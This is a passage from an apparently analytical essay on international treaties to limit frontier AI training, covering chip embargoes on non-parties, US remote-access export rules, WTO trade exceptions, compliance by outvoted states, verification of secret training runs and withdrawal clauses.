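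Under Article 8(4) of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, only states that belong to a regional fisheries organisation, or agree to apply its measures, may fish the stocks it regulates. This binds parties to the Agreement even if they have not joined the regional body. States outside both can claim the freedom to fish on the high seas, so regional bodies have restricted imports from them. In the late 1990s the Atlantic tuna commission told its members to stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were undermining its quotas. All three later became members. Some shipowners responded to such measures by re-registering their vessels in other lenient countries, and data-centre companies might similarly move from one non-party to another.

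The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) exerts similar pressure without a treaty. It has about forty members, issues non-binding standards on money laundering and terrorist financing, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, none of which was then a member. All had done enough to leave the list by 2006, including Russia, which passed a new law, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. Banks do much of the enforcing because they treat customers from listed countries as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that being put on even the FATF's milder "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

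The FATF's lists have not worked on every country. Iran and North Korea have remained under its most severe warnings for many years. Both were already largely cut off from international banking, so they had less to lose from being listed. A country can also pass the laws the FATF wants and then fail to enforce them, which is easier than hiding a large data centre.

The FATF fits a wider pattern that Krisch describes in *The Decay of Consent* (2014). He studied antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing to see whether the need for global public goods was pushing international law away from consent. He found that formal law still relied largely on consent, but governments increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral measures, where consent counts for less and powerful states often stand above the others. By this account, a state that refused a training treaty would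 remain legally free but still face pressure from whoever controls the things it needs.

### Who controls the chips

Few products are as easy to deny to non-parties as AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain with very few companies at each main step. The table adds where those companies are headquartered.

| Step | Main suppliers | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, for the vast majority | United States |
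| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan |
| Building the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |

An embargo by these four would cut an importing country off from nearly all leading AI chips. The United States can do much of this alone, because its export rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC therefore needs American permission for some sales from Taiwan. The other three governments can also block exports themselves. The Netherlands, for example, has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

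### What the draft treaties deny to non-parties

MIRI's draft for a US–China coalition gives non-parties a reason to join by restricting their access to chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Article VI sets out who may buy what.

| Item | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
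| Machines for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with the technical body's authorisation and tracking |

The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. Otherwise, a state might join, build a chip industry with the other parties' help, and then withdraw. The council can also cap annual chip production to prevent a party from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

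The third row covers many ordinary chips. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its circuits are at least as fine as those of the 28-nanometre generation, which manufacturers introduced around 2011. Cars, televisions and phones contain such chips. The technical body could approve ordinary sales, but a non-party would depend on that body's permission for a large part of its economy. L would be high even for a country with no interest in AI, which might help recruitment but would also make the treaty look like a general economic weapon.

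Under the draft, non-parties could still rent AI chips over the internet, as long as the chips were in a party's supervised data centre. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals, or on access to the models themselves, as a possible further step. Supervised rental weakens the incentive to join, but it also gives a reluctant country less reason to build its own data centres and lets inspectors see what the rented chips are doing. If the aim is to prevent dangerous training, these benefits may matter more than another ratification.

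### The American rule on remote access

One supplier can restrict chip sales without a treaty, but only so far. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But American officials had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have bought those chips and shipped them home.

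On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this practice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide substantial computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after buying the chips.

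One Nvidia H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the threshold equals about 758 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they would need these times for a training run:

| Size of run | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A little over a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | More than ten years |

The American threshold would seriously hinder a frontier run, but a company staying under it could still exceed the limit in MIRI's drafts within six weeks. A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, though training across them would be slower and harder.

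The rule also puts pressure on other governments. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, though companies based in the United States are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. None of these countries voted for the American policy, but each must now help enforce it or risk losing its own access.

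Early reports suggest that the restrictions hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot, one of those developers, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, but a delay of that length would help anyone trying to slow the field down.

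The rule is weaker evidence that denial can bring a state into a treaty. It does not offer China access in return for limiting its training, and the United States accepts no limit on US training. China cannot avoid L in the joining condition by changing its conduct, so the rule gives it no reason to change. A coalition would have to add a credible promise to supply any state that joined, and to keep supplying it after the next US election.

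American policy has been too unsteady to make such a promise easy to believe. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the previous government's worldwide licensing scheme. Quartz (2026) reported that this left it unclear whether Chinese companies could obtain Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In January 2026 the government moved some sales to China, including those of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Ten months later it tightened the rules on remote access. A treaty could make the terms more predictable, since no supplier could then change them alone.

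### Where denial fails

Denying a country chips encourages it to build its own chip industry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think the American restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced ones. China already makes some notable AI chips, but its manufacturers find it hard to match the leading chips in quality or volume without ASML's best machines. The pressure is therefore strongest when restrictions begin, and a coalition that spent ten years negotiating might have little left to withhold.

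Smuggling weakens an embargo from the start. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 10,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. Smuggled chips usually end up with many buyers, which makes such a run harder, but a government could gather them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, a much stronger safeguard than current export controls.

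An embargo also leaves a non-party with the chips it bought earlier. Even the United States has been reluctant to restrict chips already in use. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told data centres acting in good faith that they could keep using installed chips. The new rule is tougher and gives centres that were already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, but the only penalty they face under it is the loss of future supplies. A state that expected a treaty could stockpile chips before the embargo began and use them for several years.

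Those chips would become more useful as training became more efficient. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reproduce, in the same training time, a model that first needed 30,000 of them. It uses the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, with the compute required falling to a third every year.

| Years later | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 370 |

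In less than three and a half years, the 758 chips that the American rule leaves available would be enough. A coalition could lower its own threshold in response, but it would then have to look for ever smaller shipments and clusters. Denial can delay a determined non-party, but the length of the delay depends partly on whether researchers elsewhere keep publishing better methods.

The largest non-parties are the hardest to influence. A coalition without the United States would include ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, so in principle it could cripple American AI. But Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, and their chip companies rely on American software, machines and customers. An embargo would probably harm them far more than it could benefit them. The United States threatened supporters of the shipping framework, and it would probably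 respond to an embargo in a similar way.

China is more exposed to a chip embargo but can retaliate. In October 2025, the United States widened its export controls, and China responded with sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks, both governments had suspended their new measures for a year. Nordhaus's model excludes retaliation because his treaty forbids it. Against a state this large, S also includes a cost to the coalition, and p falls as that cost rises.

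Denial would look much stronger if the United States and China both joined. Most of the chip industry is either in those two countries or subject to their export rules, and no other country could easily replace what they withheld. Denial is therefore a good way to extend a limit from the two leaders to everyone else, but it would work poorly against either of them.

### Trade law and the security exception

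An excluded state could complain that the coalition was breaking trade law. The United States, China and most other countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most export bans and requires members to treat one another equally. A rule that let Nvidia sell chips to parties but not to non-parties would conflict with both requirements unless an exception applied.

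Article XX of the GATT allows measures that are necessary to protect human life, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The best-known precedent, decided under a related exception for natural resources, concerns American restrictions on shrimp from countries whose fleets drowned sea turtles. In 1998 WTO judges accepted the aim but found that the United States had treated exporting countries unequally. In 2001 they accepted a more flexible version of the restrictions. A training coalition would have a better case if it negotiated with outsiders first and, like the Montreal Protocol, allowed sales to non-parties that could show they kept to the limit.

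Article XXI allows a state to take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, for example in an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel held in 2019 that judges may decide whether an emergency exists, but left the state considerable freedom in how to respond. The exception suits an embargo on AI chips fairly well, since the chips are a direct means of creating the danger. It would be harder to use it to justify a uniform tariff that also covers a non-party's wine and furniture. Nordhaus thought that relying on existing exceptions would cast doubt on his tariff's legitimacy, so he wanted governments to amend trade law to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, so the states facing the tariff could block the amendment.

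Trade law would probably do little to stop a determined coalition. No state ever challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade ban at the WTO. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States tightened them in each of the next two years. When a WTO panel ruled in 2022 that national security did not justify American steel tariffs, the United States rejected the decision and appealed to a court that has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. The GATT also exempts action under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security, so a Security Council resolution could settle the legal question if no permanent member vetoed it. The greater danger is that other governments would copy the method for less serious purposes. Nordhaus credited open trade with large gains in living standards and thought a club should accept that risk only if its benefits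 were clear.

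## Whether outvoted and excluded states comply

A government can still break a rule even if a vote legally binds it or an embargo pushes it into ratifying the treaty. This danger is central to Helfer's theory of rules that bind members of a treaty or international organisation without their acceptance. An outvoted party would be bound this way, as would a non-party that the Security Council orders to obey a training limit.

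### Why binding more states can reduce compliance

Governments rarely join treaties they expect to break, so compliance is often good, though sometimes only because the treaties require little. A rule that binds states without their acceptance prevents them from avoiding the obligation by staying out. But some of those states would never have accepted the rule and have good reason to break it, so non-compliance may increase.

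A government that dislikes such a rule can try to renegotiate it, use an escape clause, leave the treaty or disobey. Helfer expects disobedience to be the usual choice. Renegotiation requires the consent of states that have just got what they wanted, and many treaties have no escape clause that fits. Leaving means giving up the treaty's other benefits, so he found it hard to imagine a state quitting the WTO over one lost case. A state that disobeys loses little if nobody notices, and perhaps only some reputation if somebody does. In the early 1990s, for example, former Soviet states could not cut ozone-depleting chemicals as the Montreal Protocol required. Leaving would have made them worse off and the other parties refused to renegotiate, so they were tempted not to comply.

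In Helfer's account, the trade-off disappears when complying is each state's best option as long as the others comply too. This depends mainly on what he calls the problem structure: how many states are involved, what each stands to gain or lose, and what each knows about the others. A reluctant state may also comply if members can withhold valuable benefits from states that break the rule, if powerful countries reward compliance and punish violations, or if years of meetings and reviews change what its government wants.

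### Terrorism, the environment and human rights

Helfer's best case is the financing of terrorism, which he compares to a game called the Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which feeds each of them better than the hares they could catch alone, but the stag escapes if any of them goes after a hare. Freezing terrorists' money likewise works well only if every country does it, and once all of them do, none gains by stopping. Each state lacks assurance that the others will take part. Helfer thought the Security Council had provided that assurance in resolution 1373 by making the duty universal. By April 2007, 156 states had ratified the financing treaty on which the Council had drawn.

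But ratification is weak evidence of compliance, and terrorist attacks continued. Helfer therefore considered a less hopeful game, the Weakest Link, in which the least secure airport determines how safe everyone is from hijacking. Countries that terrorists rarely target have little reason to spend on security, so richer states have to help or pressure them.

Compliance is harder to secure in environmental treaties. Their benefits are usually cumulative, so a state gains by polluting no matter what the others do, a Prisoner's Dilemma like Hardin's pasture. A majority vote can formally bind a state that would otherwise have stayed outside the stricter rule, but that state may still free ride by disobeying it. Helfer observed that majority rules had so far operated only where the parties largely agreed, and that in those conditions the vote "does very little work". If costs fall unevenly, compliance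 depends on penalties. When Mauritania broke the Montreal Protocol, the other parties withdrew its developing-country status and some important benefits that came with it.

Compliance with unwanted rules is worst in human rights. A government doesn't need other governments' cooperation to stop torturing its own prisoners, so assurance that they will comply gives it no new reason to do so. The unwanted rules in this field come from courts and committees that read treaties more broadly than governments expected. According to a 1995 report that Helfer cites, states carried out, or said they would carry out, only about 30% of the UN Human Rights Committee's decisions. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights agreements after rulings in effect abolished the death penalty there.

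### Which kind of problem a training limit is

A limit on frontier training could belong to any of these categories, depending on how dangerous a government thinks training is. Suppose two rival states can each do a frontier training run, and each run has the same independent chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 1,000. If there is no disaster, a state that trains alone gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both train safely, each gains 20. If neither trains, both get zero. The table gives one state's expected result.

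| Chance of disaster per run | Trains alone | Both hold back | Both train | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 0 | 18 | −101 |
| 5% | 45 | 0 | −79 | −145 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | −174 | −190 |
| 50% | −450 | 0 | −745 | −550 |

At 0.1%, the state would rather both sides train than both stop, so it sees the limit as a pointless restriction imposed by foreigners, much as some governments see human rights rulings. At 5%, it wants a limit but would gain by cheating, as in the environmental case. At 10%, it prefers to do whatever its rival does, whether that is training or holding back, as in the Stag Hunt. At 50%, it holds back whatever its rival does. With these invented payoffs, the Stag Hunt applies only between about 9% and 12%.

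Scher and colleagues argue for the hopeful end of the table. They call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the apparent incentive to cheat an illusion. They also write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, though that figure is for AI development as a whole, not a single training run. The case for the environmental category is that governments talk about serious risks while continuing to support their own developers, as a state would if it feared the danger but feared falling behind more. A government that thinks the danger is science fiction belongs in the top row.

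A vote is needed mainly when governments disagree, and the outvoted governments will often be those that think the danger is smallest. Helfer's favourable case is therefore least likely to apply to them. The exception is a government that takes the danger seriously but voted no because it expected others to cheat, which might comply if it could check that they were complying too.

Even in a Stag Hunt, a legal duty to hold back gives a state little assurance that its rivals will do so. In the 10% row, a state should hold back only if it is at least 62% confident that its rival will. If it needed the same confidence that five independent rivals would all hold back, it would have to be about 91% sure of each.

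The threat of losing chips and trade could make most importing countries comply, but not the United States or China. Years of shared inspections and reviews might change how those two see the danger, but a frontier training run takes only months, so either could finish one before its view changed.

### The refugee quotas of 2015

One of the European Union's most contentious majority decisions is a useful example of what outvoted governments do, because it set a quota for each state. In September 2015, after large numbers of refugees had reached Greece and Italy, EU governments decided to relocate 120,000 of them to other member states. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against, and Finland abstained (Šelo Šabić 2017, *Implementation of Solidarity and Fear*). Poland voted in favour but opposed the decision after a change of government, according to the Hungarian news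 site Atlatszo.

The figures in the table come from the European Commission's *Progress report on the European Agenda on Migration* (2017). They run to 14 November 2017 and also include a smaller voluntary scheme adopted in the same month as this decision.

| State | Vote | People allotted | People taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 | 0% |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 | 0.4% |
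| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 | 1.8% |
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | 728 | 17% |
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,980 | 95% |
| Poland | For | 6,182 | 0 | 0% |
| Spain | For | 9,323 | 1,301 | 14% |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | 9,169 | 33% |

Together the four outvoted states took 8% of their allotment, and the other EU states in the scheme took 31%. Part of the general shortfall came from a drop in eligible arrivals after the EU's March 2016 deal with Turkey, rather than from defiance. The final count was little different. UNHCR's *EU Emergency Relocation Mechanism* (2017) reports 33,154 relocations by the end of 2017, including those to non-EU countries such as Norway, with no further arrivals in Romania or Slovakia.

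A government's vote did not always predict what it did. Romania was outvoted but took a larger share than Spain, which had voted with the majority. Poland voted yes, but its record was as bad as Hungary's because an election had replaced the government that cast the vote. A training treaty would face the same risk, since a government that accepts a limit cannot guarantee that its successor will accept it too.

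Hungary and Slovakia first challenged the decision in court, arguing among other things that EU leaders had promised to settle the matter by consensus. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in September 2017, holding that such a promise could not change the voting rule in the EU treaties. It also rejected the argument that the scheme's poor results proved it unsuitable, partly because some states' refusal to cooperate had caused those results.

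The Commission then sued Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic. It said in a statement carried by WiredGov that, unlike these three, all other member states had made pledges and relocated people in recent months. Slovakia had taken only 16 people, which was apparently enough to avoid a lawsuit.

The ruling came on 2 April 2020, two and a half years after the scheme had expired, so it was too late to make the three governments comply. The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020) explains that they could not escape the duty just by invoking public order and internal security, but would have needed specific evidence about individual applicants. Nor could a state stop taking part because it had decided that the scheme was not working. The judgment only declared that the three had broken the law, and financial penalties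 would have required a further case.

### What follows for weaker institutions

Few international bodies have nearly as much power over their members as the EU. Its court has compulsory jurisdiction, and its budget pays large sums to several of the states that refused. In 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a different judgment on asylum. An AI agency would probably have no such court and no subsidies to withhold. Three governments defied the EU for two years without paying a fine, and a superpower could defy an AI agency more easily.

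The quotas were an unusually hard test of compliance, though. EU governments regularly lose votes on fishing, farming or product standards and then carry out the resulting laws. The quotas concerned who may live in a country, which many voters thought their own parliament should decide. A ban on frontier training would be more like the quotas than like those ordinary laws.

Hungary also behaved as Helfer's theory predicts, staying in the EU and keeping the benefits of membership while ignoring the rule. The EU could tolerate this because each refugee another country accepted was still a gain. Its later asylum rules, adopted in 2024, let governments pay €20,000 for each person they decline to take. But no payment could make up for an AI training run that produced an uncontrollable system.

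### Whether people obey a rule more when they voted for it

Majority rule might itself improve compliance if a vote made a sanction more acceptable. The economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this in 2006 with groups of three people, each given 20 points. Every point a member contributed gave each of the three half a point, so someone who kept all 20 gained 10 at the others' expense. A "law" required everyone to contribute everything. The severe version fined violators 14 points, enough to make cheating unprofitable, while the mild version fined them only 4.

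| Rule | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No law | About 30% |
| Mild law, imposed by the researchers | About 38% |
| Mild law, chosen by vote | About 64% |
| Severe law, imposed by the researchers | About 93% |

The weak fine raised compliance only a little when the researchers imposed it, but much more when the group had chosen it. Tyran and Feld concluded that a vote in favour led people to expect cooperation from others, and that people tend to obey when they expect others to. The vote thus gave people some of the assurance about others that cooperation in a Stag Hunt requires. An imposed fine large enough to deter raised compliance even more than the weak fine the group had chosen.

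Groups that vote for a fine may cooperate more because they contain more cooperative people. A 2010 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman separated this effect from the effect of voting itself. Students in groups of four played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for ten rounds. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 10. The group then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 to 48, so that cooperating became the best reply to a partner who cooperated. A computer randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and chose for the group. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, which the vote had imposed on some and the computer on others.

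In the next round, 72% of players cooperated when the vote had introduced the fine and 50% when the computer had. Among players who had voted for the fine, the figures were 82% and 58%. There was no clear difference among those who had voted against it, who are the closest counterpart to an outvoted party.

Results from students may not apply to states. Each student acted alone, had only a few dollars at stake and could not leave the game, whereas a government's delegate casts a vote that ministries, companies and a later government have to obey. The information in a vote might still carry over, because a large majority shows each member that many others intend to comply. For a training limit, though, 150 votes from countries without frontier developers would reveal very little about what the two countries with the most chips will do.

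### Finding a forbidden training run

Inspections can supply the assurance that a vote doesn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared data centres do only what their owners report, and they must find any centres that nobody has declared. The researchers describe six possible sources of evidence:

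- security features built into the chips
- taps on the cables that carry data between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Any of the six might eventually be enough by itself, but the first three need substantial research before they could stop a determined government from getting around them. The last three are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise treats interviews and whistleblowers as critical if states need verification soon, because both have precedents and require no new technology.

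Inspectors can check a declared centre by rerunning small parts of its reported work on trusted computers to confirm that the records are genuine. They then compare the total reported computation with what the chips could have done, estimated from power use. The accuracy required depends on the limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. A 10% error in the estimate could therefore hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's drafts impose their ban, but not a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

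Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for 90 days would reach about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the limit in MIRI's drafts. Cheating therefore becomes harder to detect each time a majority votes to lower the limit.

Satellites are useful mainly for finding large sites. An H100-type chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 30,000 of them need roughly 42 megawatts, along with power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from above. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Even at a large site, a photograph cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods.

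The more people know about a secret training run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. If the government chose loyal staff and cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 100 people would be only about 10%. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for foreign agencies to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Their draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

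Verification is much weaker in a non-party, which has no duty to let anyone in.

| Evidence | In a party | In a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Can check declared centres and, with approval, suspected sites | Only by invitation |
| Satellites | Find large sites, and parties may not interfere | Find large sites, but the state may freely hide them |
| Chip records | Track chips from factory to data centre | Show past imports, but miss smuggled and home-made chips |
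| Whistleblowers | Have legal protection and a reporting channel | Risk punishment as spies, with asylum abroad at best |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors inside a data centre to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That is plausible for a declared centre with permanent inspectors. At other suspected sites, the November 2025 draft gives a party 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has called for an inspection. That is long enough to erase records, though too short to move a large cluster. The party must also have approved the inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 such visits a year.

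A treaty can count a party's refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, so the other parties need not prove what inspectors would have found. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already treats a lack of cooperation as a sign of guilt. A non-party's refusal is much weaker evidence that it is hiding something, since few countries let foreigners inspect their data centres without a treaty.

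Detection also does not stop a state from defying a rule openly. The Commission repeatedly reported that Hungary had relocated no asylum seekers, and Hungary still took none. Proof that one state had broken a training limit might even lead others to resume training, because they would no longer have the assurance of others' compliance that made their own restraint worthwhile.

### Leaving the treaty

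A majority can bind an outvoted party only until that party leaves. Suppose the party would lose 30 units of value by leaving, mostly through lost access to chips and trade, and 8 units each time the majority halves the compute threshold. Three halvings would bring its losses to 24, so it would stay. A fourth would bring them to 32, and it would do better to leave. A credible threat to leave will influence the vote, so the party may never have to do it. The terms of withdrawal therefore limit the majority's power as much as the voting rule does.

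Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues makes it hard for a state to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes easier exit terms for an agreement among China and NATO members.

| Question | November 2025 draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice? | 12 months | Four months |
| On what grounds? | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
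| What happens to the chips? | The state gives up or disables large clusters and chipmaking machines | No special rule |
| What happens afterwards? | Other states may still use force to stop dangerous work | No special rule |
| How long does the treaty last? | Indefinitely | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

The two notice periods address different risks. Finke worries that a non-party could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party with four months' notice could resume training before the newcomer overtook it. Scher and colleagues worry about a party withdrawing, and a year gives the others time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. Under either proposal, a government that kept 30,000 suitable chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP a little over three months after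 its notice ended.

The chip rule is meant to prevent that run, but it depends on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave the treaty. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States would have to give up or disable about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, which no president is likely to do. The rule could still have a legal effect, because a state that kept its chips would break the treaty while still a party, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention leaving does not erase earlier violations. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would work without the departing state's help, but either government could also use them to cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated crisis.

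North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the drafters wanted such a rule. The treaty lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In early 1993 the IAEA, suspecting that North Korea had made undeclared plutonium, demanded access to two sites. North Korea gave notice in March, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many parties, including the United States, have never accepted the withdrawal as valid.

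The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it soon extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that they had been monitoring. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them several times, but the programme continued. The inspectors had detected the problem a decade before, when North Korea was still a party, but the other states had no way to stop it from leaving with the material.

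A treaty could also omit a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party then generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would choose this option if every state capable of frontier training had joined, since no outsider could then catch up. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could leave for about 14 years.

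The United States is unlikely to accept a ban on withdrawal, having left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement twice. A government that can leave an agreement may tolerate the risk of being outvoted. If the drafters bar withdrawal, the leading AI powers will have even more reason to insist on a veto.

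## Whether a majority of states may rightfully bind the rest

Hungary refused its refugee quota because it thought other governments had no right to decide who lived in Hungary, whatever the EU treaties said. A government that had to stop its companies from training AI models could make a similar claim. A vote can be legally valid and still be unfair to the state that loses it. Whether it is unfair depends on what a state's consent is supposed to protect and on who is endangered if that state refuses.

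### What consent protects

The usual defence of requiring a state's consent appeals to self-government. If Canada's elected parliament rejects a treaty and other states impose it anyway, Canadians have to live with a decision by governments they cannot vote out. This defence is weaker for a dictatorship, whose refusal may express only the ruler's wishes. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, values a state's freedom for what it does for its citizens, but adds that international law can also respect the capacity of people under authoritarian rule to govern themselves one day.

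Besson (2016) argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* that consent also helps weak states resist domination by powerful states and coalitions. Without a consent requirement, a group of rich countries could write AI rules that suited their own companies and impose them on Kenya or Peru.

Governments also tend to know better than foreigners how a rule will harm their own country. For example, other states may not realize that a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would hurt a country with no frontier developer, whose health ministry might be planning a medical model in languages that American and Chinese models handle badly. If other states need that country's consent, they have to listen to its objection and perhaps make an exception.

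### The case against a universal veto

Guzman accepts that requiring consent has benefits but thinks international lawyers overrate them. Suppose a rule would make nine states better off by 10 each and a tenth worse off by 5. The ten together would gain 85, but if every state must consent, the tenth can block the rule. Guzman calls this a status quo bias, since a veto can stop changes that would help nearly everyone as well as harmful ones. Under the status quo in AI, developers may train what they like, so giving every state a veto favours the countries where those developers work.

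Guzman also doubts that consent does much to make states comply. Developing countries accepted strict patent and copyright rules as a condition of joining the WTO, and compliance has been a problem ever since. The ban on war crimes is worth having if it prevents some of them, even though armies commit them in almost every major war. By the same reasoning, a training limit that some states broke could be worth imposing if each run it prevented made the world a little safer, but it would be worth much less if a single run could be fatal.

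Requiring unanimity can make an existing rule less legitimate when one state blocks a replacement that most states want. This would happen to a compute threshold within a few years if nobody could update it.

Pavel makes a more fundamental criticism, denying that unlimited freedom to refuse protects sovereignty at all. A state's control of its territory is worth little unless its neighbours must respect the border whether or not they agree to. Even the rule that treaties need consent has to bind states that never accepted it, or nothing would make their consent count.

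Pavel borrows here from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people without common laws would disagree about their rights, impose their own interpretations on one another, and have no assurance that others would respect what was theirs. States can be in much the same position. In 1994 Canada withdrew disputes over its fisheries enforcement from the ICJ's jurisdiction, two days before passing a law that let its officers board foreign trawlers on the high seas. When they seized a Spanish trawler the next year, the court could not hear Spain's complaint.

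Pavel would replace the Vienna Convention with a new version that lists subjects states would decide by majority or supermajority, including climate change, the global commons and the use of force. Ordinary treaties would still need each state's consent. The new convention would at first bind only the states that joined it and would later become customary international law, so a state determined to object could probably stay outside it for a long time.

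Pavel responds to the worry about weak states by arguing that consent already protects them poorly. The United States threatened Brazil, India and others with reduced access to its market if they did not accept the patent rules. But the shipping negotiations showed that a powerful state can put the same pressure on states that vote. Pavel concedes that majority voting would reproduce such inequalities unless every state first had secure basic rights.

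The argument shows that some rules must bind every state, but a compute threshold is not obviously one of them. States can respect one another's borders without agreeing on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A duty not to expose other populations to catastrophe is much closer to the rules that sovereignty presupposes, and supporters of a training limit could present the limit as a way to carry out that duty.

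### Danger to people who have no say

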